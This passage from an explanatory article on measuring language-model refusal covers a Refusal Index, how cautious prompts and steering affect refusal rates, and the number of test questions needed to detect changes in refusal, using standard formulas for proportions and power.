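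The study also used four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Across five models, the refusal rate's standard deviation averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. So more cautious prompts made the models refuse more without making them much better at choosing what to refuse. Steering with a constant push could do the same. Measuring the index with and without steering, and comparing the result with that of a cautious prompt, would help check for this.

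The index requires a model that will answer when told to, and its estimates are noisy in small samples. At least one published figure also needs checking, because the reported score of 0.25 for Gemma 3 12B falls outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

### How many questions are enough?

The following calculations use standard formulas for proportions. If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

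$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a refusal rate of $p = 0.5$ measured on $n = 100$ questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 questions per entity type, which is enough to detect a jump to nearly 100% refusals but not a modest decline after an update.

Suppose that the true refusal rate fell from 50% to 40%. With 100 separate questions for each version, a test at the 5% level would detect the drop only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time (a power of 80%), each version needs about

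$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.4 \cdot 0.6)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

questions. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

Asking both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If the new version stops refusing 15% of the questions and starts refusing another 5%, the net drop is again 10 points, but about 150 shared questions are enough. The questions should concern entities unknown to both versions, with only one question per entity, since several questions about the same obscure player aren't independent.

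If the steered model refuses none of 100 questions about known entities, its true refusal rate on such questions could still be as high as 3%.
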